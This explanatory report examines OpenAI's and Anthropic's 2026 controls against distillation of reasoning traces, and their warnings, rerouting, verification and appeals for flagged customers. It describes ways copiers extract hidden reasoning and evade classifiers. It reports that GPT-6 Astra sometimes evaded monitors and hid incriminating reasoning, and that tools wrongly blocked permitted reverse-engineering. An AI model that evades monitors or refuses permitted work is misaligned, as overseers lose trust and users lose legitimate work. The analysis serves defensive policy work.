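The 54% success rate is for attacks on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, more than a month after it says it disrupted the July campaign. The operators can't have attacked that model, and their success rate against an older one may have been higher or lower. Multiplying 16,000 requests by 54% therefore wouldn't give a sound estimate of how many traces they took.

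Unlike the test's attackers, real copiers risk losing their accounts after each failed attempt, which should make them less successful than the test suggests. But they can use human ingenuity, spend months on one weakness and share what they find, and a partner's service may lack the newest protections. Copiers may also accept a rough paraphrase of the reasoning, so the success rate depends heavily on how the tester defines success.

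Outside testers find some of the flaws that a company's own red team misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that outside researchers found a gap left by OpenAI's August fixes and that the company closed the gap on 23 October.

To measure live extraction, OpenAI would need to count how many suspicious requests returned protected reasoning before and after the change. It could do this by comparing replies with the hidden reasoning on its servers. The count would be a minimum because it would miss any method that OpenAI's detectors don't recognise.

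### How much the hidden reasoning adds

Blocking extraction of the reasoning justifies the burden on honest customers only if the reasoning helps a copier substantially more than the ordinary answers do. OpenAI tested this for cybersecurity skills in the internal study described in the first section, which compared a student that saw the teacher's exact reasoning traces with a baseline student that saw only what a normal user sees. The concern is that a student can learn attack skills from answers that are harmless in themselves, so refusing harmful requests wouldn't stop a copier from acquiring those skills.

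Training had two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, a student learns to imitate the examples. O'Shei describes the second as lightweight reinforcement learning, in which a student attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well.

The student with exact traces generally led after the first stage, but after the second it led only at the highest inference budget (the amount of computation a student may use on a task). Press accounts describe the second result differently. Asianet Newsable says the advantage persisted at higher budgets, and O'Shei reports that students with exact traces did better after both stages, without mentioning that they fell behind at smaller budgets.

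One possible explanation is that a student trained on long traces learns to reason at length and does badly when it has to stop early. Another is that practice let the baseline student find its own way of reasoning, so it no longer needed the teacher's. The study can't settle which is right, but under either explanation the traces would matter most to a copier who can use a lot of computation each time the student runs. A state-backed group looking for one serious software flaw might well use that much, while a company selling a cheap chatbot might not.

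OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit how much cyberattack capability spreads through distillation. The results support a cautious version of that claim. Both students in the study learned from the teacher, so comparing them shows how much exact traces add, but not how much the baseline student gained from ordinary outputs. The baseline also included summaries of the reasoning, and the study can't show whether withholding those would make much difference. It also doesn't show how many traces a copier needs, so it is unclear whether 16,000 would have been useful.

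O'Shei argues that the protections hide reasoning tokens that honest users pay for. Customers need to see the reasoning when a model works through a long task alone, because it often contains the first sign that something has gone wrong. Without it, a program might delete files or send money before anyone notices. But OpenAI was already withholding the full traces, and the November changes mainly block ways of getting around that. Customers still have the summaries and a record of the model's actions, although a summary can leave out the part of the reasoning that would have alerted them to a problem.

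Full traces might also be a less reliable warning than O'Shei hopes. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools, so the company may notice a problem that a customer can't see, but that helps the customer only if OpenAI steps in or warns them before any damage is done.

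## Anthropic's stepped controls of August to October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, estimated that new methods cut the amount of data that distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99%. The company called this early evidence. The estimate covers real distillers, while OpenAI's November test, more than five weeks later, measured how often simulated attackers accessed hidden reasoning.

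*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report by 许 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three layers of defence. The first limits where a reasoning trace can go after Claude writes it. The second is a classifier that blocks requests for the trace. The third penalises repeated attempts with charges, tighter usage limits and bans.

All three protect the reasoning more than the answers, and Anthropic ran an experiment to show why. It trained one student model on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of them, then tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The first student solved 80.4% of the tasks and the second solved 71.8%, or 43 fewer. But any paying customer can get the summaries, and the student trained on them still solved most of the tasks. The reported scores don't include the student's result before training, so it isn't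 clear how much of the 71.8% came from Claude.

The table sets out the controls. The last column is partly inference from how each one works.

| Control | What triggers it | Whom it affects | How an honest customer gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on earlier messages | A change to anything sent before a reasoning trace | API accounts created since 31 August, and older accounts that opt in | Add new messages and leave the old ones alone |
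| Limits on who can read a trace | Sending a trace to an older model or, for Claude Sonnet 5.5, from another organisation | Everyone using the newest models | Return to the original model or organisation |
| Two-stage classifier | A request that looks like an attempt to extract reasoning | Everyone using the main current models | Reword the request |
| Charge for blocked requests, since 24 September | A block by a safeguard with a false positive rate below 0.1% | Anyone whose request such a safeguard blocks | Avoid further blocks |
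| Usage cap | Repeated extraction attempts | The accounts that make them | Stop sending the requests that cause the blocks |
| Ban | Links to a distillation campaign | The accounts Anthropic links | Appeal |

### Limits on reusing a reasoning trace

As at OpenAI, the customer's software holds the model's reasoning and sends it back with each later request. Anthropic calls each piece a thinking block and adds a signature, a code that lets its servers check where the block came from. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, the servers now run two checks on returned blocks, which the company introduced with Claude Fable 5.1.

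The first check decides whether the current model may read the block. Fable 5.1 can read reasoning from Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5 can't read reasoning from Fable 5.1. Older models have weaker protections, as KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* explains, so a copier could otherwise collect reasoning from the best model and get an older one to write it out. This check applies to every account. The API drops an unreadable block without an error and doesn't bill for it.

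As with OpenAI's change, an honest customer who moves a conversation to a cheaper model loses the earlier reasoning. The reasoning blocks stay in the customer's own records and become readable again when the conversation returns to Fable 5.1. By default, the API does not report that it has dropped them, so a developer who notices worse answers has to know which optional setting turns on that reporting.

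The second check looks for changes to anything the customer sent before the block, including earlier messages, the list of tools Claude may use, and the system prompt, which holds standing instructions. If any of it has changed, that block and every later one become invalid. The API then either rejects the whole request or drops the invalid blocks, depending on which the customer has chosen.

Suppose a company's assistant puts today's date in its system prompt. A user starts a conversation at 11:50 p.m. and asks a follow-up question at 12:10 a.m. The change of date invalidates all the reasoning from before midnight, and the user may get an error message. The company can fix this by leaving the system prompt unchanged and putting the new date in a new message.

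Shortening old messages to save money causes the same problem, as it does with OpenAI's version. Other causes Anthropic lists include adding a temporary reminder to a message and removing it later, and loading a plugin mid-conversation. Customers who use Anthropic's own applications, such as the coding tool Claude Code, and developers whose software only ever adds messages don't need to change anything.

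The API enforces the second check by default only for accounts created at or after 00:00 UTC on 31 August 2026. For older accounts, it applies only to requests that opt in. Because the default depends on when an account was created and not on how it is used, a start-up that signed up in September faces a stricter default than a copier who signed up in July.

The rule still hurts networks of fake accounts, because they depend on replacing banned accounts, and the new accounts are never exempt. A network that started with 5,000 exempt accounts and lost a tenth of them every week would have about 1,700 left after ten weeks. The operator could try to buy or steal older accounts instead, so the rule makes a stolen key from an established business more valuable.

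Exempting older accounts also hides the problem from some of the developers who need to fix it. A developer who writes a tool on an old account sees no errors, but anyone who runs it on a new account gets them at once. Anthropic warns developers about this and offers a test setting that reports which blocks would fail but still lets Claude read them. OpenAI avoided the problem by applying its version to everyone who uses GPT-6.2, including established customers, whose software may lose reasoning without anyone changing a setting.

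The second check doesn't cover Claude Mythos 5.1 or any model older than Fable 5.1. A copier willing to use an older model, as Zhipu was, can avoid the check.

许 reports that for Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning. Before this, an operator could in principle collect traces through accounts that behaved normally, then try to read them through disposable accounts. Now the account that collects a trace must also try to extract it, and so risks the ban. The limit can also affect honest customers, such as an agency that builds a product under its own account and then hands live conversations over to its client.

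### The two-stage classifier and its false alarms

A customer can pass both checks and then add a message asking Claude to repeat its reasoning. Anthropic relies on the classifier to stop this on models including Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic says it has blocked requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language and to write it between particular tags. KultureGeek reports that internal and external teams tested the filters and that Anthropic fixed the gaps they found.

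In a typical two-stage design, a lightweight first model screens every request and a slower second model examines only the requests the first one flags. Requiring both models to agree reduces false alarms, but a copier can get through by fooling either one.

Anthropic calls the system "roughly as robust" as the one that stops Claude from helping to build bioweapons, according to The Straits Times. The same robustness should be more effective against distillation, at least if the failures are scattered, because one stolen reasoning trace is almost worthless, while one dangerous answer about a pathogen may do great harm. But extraction attempts are easier to disguise than questions about bioweapons, which concern a narrow subject, because a copier can ask for Claude's reasoning on anything from tax law to chess.

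Anthropic gives the classifier's false positive rate as less than 0.1%. That should be a share of legitimate traffic, not of blocked requests, but it isn't specified whether traffic is counted in requests or conversations. Requests are the more natural reading because the charging rule applies the same 0.1% limit to blocked requests.

The difference matters to anyone who uses Claude for long tasks. A program that writes software might send 50 requests to finish one job. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.1% of requests at random, about one job in 20 would hit a block, compared with one in 1,000 if it wrongly blocked 0.1% of conversations.

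An average over all traffic also includes many requests that nobody could mistake for extraction, such as shortening an email. Suppose that one honest request in 200 asks for reasoning in some form. A maths tutoring app might ask Claude to show how it reached an answer, and a developer in Seoul might ask for an earlier explanation in Korean. If such requests caused all the false alarms, an overall rate of 0.1% would mean that the classifier blocks a fifth of them. Claude would then be close to unusable for the tutoring app despite the low overall rate.

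Anthropic measured the rate itself, and it may not always know which blocked requests were legitimate, because a copier's request to translate some reasoning can look identical to the request from Seoul. It would be useful to also have separate rates for education, translation and software testing, where false alarms are most likely.

### Charges, caps and bans

On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging for requests that its safeguards block, but only where the safeguard has a false positive rate below 0.1%. The Tribune lists the charge among the measures against persistent abusers. However, Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that legitimate users pay it too, even when Claude generates no answer.

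Charging for input on blocked attempts could greatly raise costs for a copier whose attempts mostly fail. Suppose each attempt contains 5,000 input tokens, at an illustrative price of $2 per million, and one attempt in 100 yields a trace. Each trace would cost one cent of input if blocked attempts were free, and $1 if the copier paid for all 100 attempts. At a million traces, the total would be $1 million instead of $10,000. A well-funded AI developer might still pay that, but it would have to send 100 million requests without getting its accounts banned.

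When a reseller uses a stolen API key, the company that lost the key pays for each blocked attempt to copy the model, as well as for the reseller's ordinary traffic. That company may have done nothing wrong except store the key carelessly.

The direct cost of false alarms is small for most honest customers. A business that sends a million requests a month, each with 20,000 tokens of input, would pay $40,000 for that input at the same price. If the classifier wrongly blocked 1,000 of those requests, their input would account for $40 of the total. Interrupted work is likely to cost far more, especially if the program has to restart a long task. Software that automatically retries a blocked request adds to the bill with each attempt.

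Still, customers may reasonably object to paying for an answer that Anthropic wrongly withheld. The 0.1% condition limits how often this happens on average, but the maths tutoring app might still get no answer to one in five of the requests it pays for. Refunding customers when a reviewer finds that a block was mistaken would fix this at little cost. It would also help Anthropic find the classifier's errors, since customers would have a reason to report them.

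Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning also face tighter usage limits. Press reports on the policy don't give the number of attempts that triggers a limit, how much the limit reduces usage, or when it ends. Which accounts are limited will depend on how Anthropic counts attempts. An honest company sending 20,000 requests a day could have 20 wrongly blocked, and a copier sending 50 a day could also have 20 blocked. A trigger based on the number of blocks would treat the two alike. The share of requests blocked would be a much better trigger, because it is 0.1% for the company and 40% for the copier.

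A usage cap does little to stop an operator whose accounts each send only a few requests. Anthropic relies on bans for those accounts, and says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. Clubic reports that some bans came less than two hours after a campaign began, but the typical delay could be much longer.

Banning accounts quickly can greatly reduce extraction. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, banning all 3,500 accounts after two hours would have limited the campaign to about 250,000 exchanges. A ban after two hours would do less against a single account on the lowest standard tier, which could use up nearly all of its monthly spending cap in that time.

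Anthropic's quickest bans were probably in the busiest campaigns. The average account in Moonshot's relay sent one request every four hours, so it would often send none in a two-hour period. Anthropic could ban such an account within two hours only by linking it to known accounts, for example through a shared payment card.

### What the 90 to 99% fall measures

Anthropic describes the result in slightly different ways. The opening of its October post refers to the amount of data that distillers harvested, while the post's summary for search engines refers to the rate of distillation, which Anthropic says fell by more than 90%. The narrowest wording, which The Straits Times quotes, is that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". This covers only reasoning traces, so a copier could lose 99% of them and still collect as many ordinary answers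 and summaries as before.

The phrase "than it was before" does not specify the period Anthropic used for comparison, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Anthropic's earlier figures for Alibaba can only illustrate the problem, because they count exchanges instead of reasoning tokens. Alibaba sent about 640,000 exchanges a day from late April to early June, an average of 1.6 million a day from May to July, and nearly 3 million a day at its peak. If it had then dropped to 160,000 a day, the fall would be 75% from the spring rate, 90% from the three-month average and 95% from the peak.

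An operator may also end a copying campaign because it has enough data or has finished its new model. Comparing a busy July with a quiet October would then show a large fall even if the new controls had no effect. The American agencies' public accusations of 8 September may also have made some companies more careful during the same weeks.

Extraction that Anthropic fails to detect is missing from its counts, which could distort the figure even more. The share it detects has probably dropped since the change. The classifier blocks the attempts that Anthropic knows how to recognise, so those that still get through are more likely to be of a kind it doesn't. If the share had stayed the same, the percentage fall would still be right, because both totals would be too low by the same proportion.

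The table shows the effect, assuming that Anthropic recognised 90% of all extraction before the change. The first column is the share it recognises afterwards.

| Share of extraction recognised after the change | True fall if Anthropic measured 90% | True fall if Anthropic measured 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 82% | 98% |
| 20% | 55% | 96% |
| 10% | 10% | 91% |

The upper end of Anthropic's range would hold up under almost any plausible error of this kind, but the lower end is much less robust. If 90% is the right measurement and the remaining copiers have found a method that Anthropic rarely notices, most of the measured improvement could be false.

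If Anthropic counted only suspicious-looking requests, it would miss extraction attempts that look innocent. Comparing Claude's replies with its hidden reasoning, as OpenAI could also do with its own models, would catch those, but it could miss a reasoning trace that the copier had asked Claude to translate or paraphrase.

KultureGeek points out that Anthropic counts tokens on its own platform and that nobody has independently audited the result. It adds that a fall in the count doesn't show that copiers have given up, since they may be using other providers. A copier might also move to a cloud platform that sells Claude, and if the count left out those platforms, the move would look like a success.

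OpenAI could count every success in its November test because it ran all the attacks itself, but the attackers were simulated. Anthropic's figure covers real copiers, including those who were deterred or lost their accounts, but only the ones Anthropic can detect. Each company could publish both simulated and live figures. If simulated attackers often succeeded while the live count stayed near zero, the live count would probably be missing some successes.

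Anthropic also has a natural experiment, because the check on earlier messages applies by default only to accounts created since 31 August. The company could compare how much reasoning leaks from the newer and older accounts it bans. Copiers will have moved some of their work to older accounts, which would exaggerate the difference. But if the total across both groups also fell, that would be better evidence than a single before-and-after figure.

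### The revenue, and how long the gains may last

Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. It also says providers have an incentive to do nothing, because defences cost money and distillers are paying customers.

The lost revenue was probably small for a company of Anthropic's size. At $10 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would bring in $10 million, and ten trillion $100 million. Input tokens normally cost less, and long coding conversations consist mostly of input, so the real figure could be much lower.

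Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* cites an estimate by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, based on Anthropic's stock market filing, that Anthropic received $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion between January and September 2026 from users who broke its access rules. That would be 5% to 7% of its revenue, implying a total of about $33 billion. Most of these users may not have been copying the model, because the estimate includes resold access and people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, such as Russia. Anthropic said it keeps receiving payments from rule-breakers until it identifies and blocks them.

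The two amounts measure different things, and both can be accurate. They suggest that Anthropic has so far turned away much less money than it has taken from people it says shouldn't be customers. That may be changing, since Sostav reports that the company tightened its checks on users in August and September and that owners of Russian accounts faced mass bans in October. Anthropic also filed for its stock market listing in October, which gave it a commercial reason to show investors that it can protect its models. That motive makes an outside audit of the 90 to 99% figure more valuable, though it isn't evidence that the figure is wrong.

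Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long its protections will hold against new distillation techniques, according to Clubic. When Anthropic published its estimate, it had been checking earlier messages for six weeks and charging for blocked requests for 18 days. Alibaba's campaign lasted at least three months, so a determined copier had barely had time to adapt to these measures.

The effects of the controls should also change in different ways over time. The rule for new accounts will affect a growing share of copiers' accounts as bans remove the exempt ones. The classifier is likely to weaken unless Anthropic keeps retraining it, because copiers learn something about what it detects from every blocked request. The charge will deter copiers less if models become cheaper to use, because failed attempts will also cost less.

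Anthropic says it published its methods partly to persuade other developers, cloud platforms and model hosts to build similar defences, because copiers can otherwise move to a less protected model. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 suggests that this is a serious problem. According to Anthropic, Zhipu developed it with help from leading American models, and had to use older ones after Fable's safeguards got in the way. The Tribune reports that a US government centre nevertheless judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much of that ability came from distillation. If much of it did, protecting only the newest models may be too late, because copiers can already learn enough from older ones.

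## Warnings, rerouting, verification and appeals for flagged customers

OpenAI has published more about how it treats customers whose requests suggest dangerous work in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity than about how it treats customers suspected of model extraction. Those rules are meant to hinder weapon-making and network break-ins, and none of them lists model extraction as a trigger. But they show in detail how a provider can restrict access in steps and restore it for honest customers.

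### The order of the steps

OpenAI's *Safety checks* sets out the rules for biology and chemistry. In the mildest step, OpenAI delays a streamed reply while it runs further checks. The customer gets the text late if the checks pass and no text if they fail. OpenAI also sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly crosses a high threshold gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI still describes this rule in terms of GPT-5, although the sample code beside it uses the much newer GPT-6.1 Terra.

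OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* also mentions seven days, but there the period seems to be how long the restriction lasts. When suspicious traffic passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access, and a customer who needs it back before the seven days end has to contact support. A biology customer therefore has about a week to fix the problem while the product still works, but a cybersecurity customer may first learn of the problem when requests start to fail. If OpenAI has agreed not to keep a customer's prompts, it also blocks individual requests, sometimes partway through a streamed reply.

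Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, also has a rerouting step, in which a less capable model answers the request. The table combines the rules for each subject and product.

| Step | Biology and chemistry, API | Cybersecurity, API | Cybersecurity, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | OpenAI holds the reply back during a check | Same | Same |
| Warning | Error and email | Warnings before OpenAI restricts a single end user | Possible warning to the account |
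| Time to respond | Usually seven days | None stated | None stated |
| Rerouting | None listed | None listed (requests return an error) | A weaker model answers |
| Loss of access | One end user or the whole organisation | One end user or the whole organisation, temporarily | Loss of the strongest cyber abilities, or in serious cases suspension or a ban |

A delay can also affect a whole account. In June 2026 OpenAI explained that a high volume of risky-looking requests could lead it to check everything the account sent to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. Activity in Codex could slow down the same person's use of ChatGPT. The extra checks end after a period of ordinary use, but new risky activity extends them. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice about such a check doesn't mean the customer has broken the rules.

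### Rerouting after the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI introduced rerouting for cybersecurity on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable at hacking. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. The first stage identifies anything related to cybersecurity, and the second classifies it as low-risk, harmful, or "high risk dual use", meaning work that could serve a defender or an attacker, such as searching for exploitable flaws. OpenAI reroutes some of the risky traffic and records strikes against the account, and experts review some of the most serious cases.

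OpenAI tested the second stage on deliberately difficult examples. It caught 77.8% of the prompts it should have flagged, and 37.1% of its prompt flags were correct. For the model's replies, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%. OpenAI chose to accept more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous requests. The share of correct flags on ordinary traffic could be higher or lower, because the test contained unusually hard cases and a different share of hostile ones. If it were near 24%, a flag could justify a short delay but not a suspension.

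Some customers noticed the rerouting before anyone told them. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, a paying Codex user wrote that the tool had suddenly become slower and felt different. Without a notice, the user had to turn on detailed technical logs to find out which model was answering. An entry from 12 February, a week after the launch, showed GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. The post doesn't establish why, but the switch fits the fallback that OpenAI had described.

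According to a statement quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, every version of Codex would show notices with a link to the page where users could verify their identity and regain access. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* also explained how to report a mistake from inside the tool. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, advised wrongly flagged developers to check which model had answered, then review their recent prompts and rephrase any that sounded like hacking. OpenAI expected the measure to affect a very small portion of traffic but did not say how many users it would affect.

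OpenAI also planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases, but the June rule for GPT-5.6 shows that it kept some account-level checks. GPT-5.2 is no longer the fallback for Codex subscribers because OpenAI has withdrawn it from their plans, according to the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*. OpenAI still lists rerouting among its cybersecurity measures but does not name the fallback model.

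### One flagged user among 10,000

A business can help OpenAI tell the business's users apart by sending an optional safety identifier with each request. The identifier is a code that represents one end user and stays the same over time. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing a username or email address to create it, so that OpenAI doesn't receive the original.

Suppose a software company runs a reference app for 10,000 laboratory technicians, and one of them asks a long series of questions about a dangerous virus. If the company sends OpenAI an identifier for each user, OpenAI can delay replies to that technician alone. If OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier, and every later request that uses it fails. The other 9,999 users are unaffected. The company can also have OpenAI's warnings sent straight to its support team.

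If a company with 10,000 technicians sends no user identifiers, they all look like one customer. If their questions keep crossing the threshold, the company gets errors and a warning email, and then usually has a week to search its own records for the person responsible. If nobody reads the email, or the records can't identify the user, everyone loses access because of one person. For cybersecurity, OpenAI may temporarily revoke a whole organisation's access if the organisation sends no identifiers. If the organisation does send them, OpenAI can restrict only the user involved, after human review and warnings.

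The technician may have an innocent explanation, such as a safety review requested by a hospital. OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier. The company could give the technician a new one, but OpenAI asks businesses to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, and the same exception would help a guilty user. The company would also be risking its own access, because OpenAI can still cut off the whole organisation after repeated violations. That rule could be hard on large businesses. If OpenAI wrongly blocked one user in 1,000 each year, this company, with 10,000 users, would have about ten blocked users, while a company with 100 users would probably have none.

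The method also works through legitimate resellers. OpenRouter offers access to many developers' models, and its *User tracking* warns customers that without identifiers, one user's block can affect their whole account. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar service that passes the identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This gives some protection to a reseller's honest customers, who could otherwise lose access because of what strangers do.

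Hashing email addresses gives limited privacy, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. Two businesses that hash the same address the same way also get the same code, which could let a provider connect a person's use of both products. That might help the provider trace someone copying its model, but nearly everyone it connected would be honest. A business can prevent these matches by adding its own secret string to each address before hashing it.

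### Honest users caught by the cybersecurity rules

In October 2026, some people who used Codex to reverse-engineer devices reported warnings or bans for cyber abuse. One said OpenAI had banned their account after they examined Samsung televisions, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reported refusals and safety warnings for similar work. The ban reports come from the users themselves, and there is no evidence that removing advertisements from televisions triggered the bans.

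VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first reports of bans to 12 October. Two weeks later, on 26 October, the OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni replied on X that the blocks were mostly accidental and that the company was fixing them. He said that Codex permits reverse engineering and that people shouldn't lose accounts just for doing it. He didn't say how many users were affected.

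Matt Brown, a consultant at Brown Fine Security, told reporters that the restrictions were encouraging him to buy hardware and run other models himself. He had used GLM-5.3, Zhipu's open-weight model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor on his propane tank. A false alarm can therefore lead a customer to switch to a model that the provider can't monitor.

The quality of an appeal matters as well as its speed. In the forum thread *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer of ordinary business software described receiving a warning and explaining the whole project in an appeal. The reply did not identify the prompt or the rule involved, so the developer, who routinely built login systems, backups and administrative tools, could not tell which of them to avoid mentioning.

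### What Anthropic's appeals figures leave out

Users banned by Anthropic can appeal through a form, but they must log in with the banned account to reach it. If Anthropic has put an organisation on hold, its members can request a review from the same screen. In November, Anthropic was warning of longer response times than normal. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, warnings to API customers depend on violations across their whole API account, so the software company in the example could receive one because of a single busy user.

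The latest edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers January to June 2026. The table also includes figures from the report's 2025 and January 2026 editions and from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). No AI Lockout, a campaign against account lockouts, repeats the appeal figures for late 2025. The percentages are calculated from the rounded counts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all bans reversed |
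|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Bans rose about eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have become more willing to correct them. The totals fit either explanation, and they cover every kind of ban, including those for using Claude from an unsupported country. The tens of thousands of accounts that Anthropic linked to distillation would make up less than 1% of the latest total, so the table is almost useless for judging mistakes in that group.

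The 42,000 reversals are a poor estimate of the number of wrongful bans, mainly because only 3.5% of banned users appealed. If one in 100 of the other 11 million had done nothing wrong, there would be another 110,000 wrongful bans. Some people who didn't appeal will have opened a new account, moved to a competitor or not known that they could appeal. Reviewers can also uphold a mistaken ban if they rely on the same misleading evidence as the detector. Anthropic may not yet have decided appeals from late June when it compiled the figures. The table doesn't include warnings, blocked requests or usage caps.

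Applying the 10.6% success rate to every ban would give about 1.2 million mistaken bans. That estimate is probably too high, since people who think a ban is unfair are more likely to appeal. A few successful appeals may also have come from users who did break the rules. Anthropic could get a much better estimate by having a second team review a random sample of bans that nobody appealed. Even 1,000 cases would be enough to tell whether the error rate is closer to 0.4% or 10%.

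### Verification

OpenAI lets some customers keep or regain access by proving who they are. Its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot, launched the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex, was meant to reduce the burden on defenders, because a request to find flaws in code can come from the code's owner or from an attacker. At the launch, OpenAI also withheld full API access, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale, Fortune (2026) reported.

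The programme is now called Daybreak, and its requirements have grown. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check, stronger login security and a physical security key. Those who already had access had to meet the security requirements by 1 October 2026 to keep it. OpenAI turns down applicants who are under 18 or in some regions. Approval relaxes the safeguards but doesn't remove them, and the extent depends on the model and the access tier. Support staff can't override a failed identity check.

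Users can also lose access because of OpenAI's own mistakes. OpenAI says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts, and apologised. Those users had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

OpenAI's broader organisation verification scheme controls access to some of its products and models, including for people who have never been flagged. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), the scheme began in April 2025, soon after OpenAI announced that it would remove the accounts of some users from China and North Korea. Singh reported in the Business Standard that the stated purpose was to reduce unsafe use. Initially, one identity document could verify one organisation every 90 days. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person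 can now verify only one account or organisation and may lose access if they try to verify more.

The change makes large account networks more expensive. Verifying 5,000 organisations within a year took about 1,250 people under the old rule, at four organisations each, and now takes 5,000. If recruiting each person cost $20, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure would cost $480,000 to verify, or about three cents for each of the 16 million exchanges. Adding $20 to the illustrative $13 that each account spent on output would more than double the cost per account. A well-funded developer could still pay, and resellers already forge documents or recruit real people.

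Verification does little against a registered company that copies a model under its own name, or against someone using a stolen API key whose owner has already passed the check. Customers who fail OpenAI's organisation check keep their existing access, so copiers can still try to copy the models they could already use. This policy is a valuable safeguard for honest customers, because a blurred passport photo doesn't shut down a working product.

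Verification often excludes ordinary customers. OpenAI requires a current, physical government document from a supported country and rejects student cards, scans and digital driving licences. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer described completing the process, being told it had succeeded, and then being rejected with no chance to retry. OpenAI doesn't explain individual decisions, so a rejected customer can't tell whether the problem was a misspelt address or a risk flag.

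Nationality and location can matter separately. In the forum thread *Organization Verification Policy*, one user noted that the identity checker's software recognises Russian internal passports even though OpenAI doesn't support API use in Russia. OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* warns that using the API from an unlisted place may lead to suspension. A Russian developer living in a supported country might have a document the software can read and still not know whether OpenAI will accept it.

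In the same thread, a user complained that the company checking the documents did not disclose how long it kept people's data or which other databases it consulted. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* explains that OpenAI requires documents for compliance and security and makes no exceptions, but it doesn't cover retention. A leaked passport is harder to replace than a leaked password, so customers have good reason to want to know how long a scan will be kept before they submit it. For companies, a check of official registration records could replace some personal documents, though a copier might pass that check with a shell company like MiniMax's.

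### What carries over to extraction

The delay also suits model extraction, and OpenAI already uses one on streamed output that might expose its models' reasoning. A warning followed by seven days of normal service would work badly. A biology classifier can block the few dangerous answers while the account stays open, but someone copying a model can benefit from thousands of answers that are individually harmless. At Alibaba's peak of 3 million exchanges a day, a week's notice would have allowed another 21 million. A provider could lower the account's limit when it sends the warning, then restore the limit when the customer gives a good explanation.

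Rerouting flagged accounts to a weaker model would reduce the number of strong answers a copier collects through them. Honest customers need each reply to name the model that wrote it, but that label would also let a copier discard the weaker answers. So a provider that reroutes openly should expect to withhold its best outputs, but not to spoil the rest of the copier's data.

Safety identifiers would help honest businesses that have one user trying to copy the model. Providers can't rely on them alone, because the customer creates them. An operator could invent 10,000 identifiers and send ten requests under each, and every one would look like a light user. The provider would also have to watch the organisation's total usage and look for identifiers that behave alike. The strikes that OpenAI records against accounts have a similar weakness when requests are spread thinly, as in the July campaign,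 which averaged only about four requests per user.

The triggers are the hardest part to reuse, because copying a model can involve questions on any subject. Trusted access is easier to adapt. A team that tests models on thousands of maths problems is one of the customers most likely to set off an extraction detector. It could register its accounts and purpose in advance, and the provider could then leave those accounts alone within an agreed volume. OpenAI's strongest cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, accepts requests only from internet addresses that the customer has listed. The same condition would make a stolen API key much less useful to a reseller.

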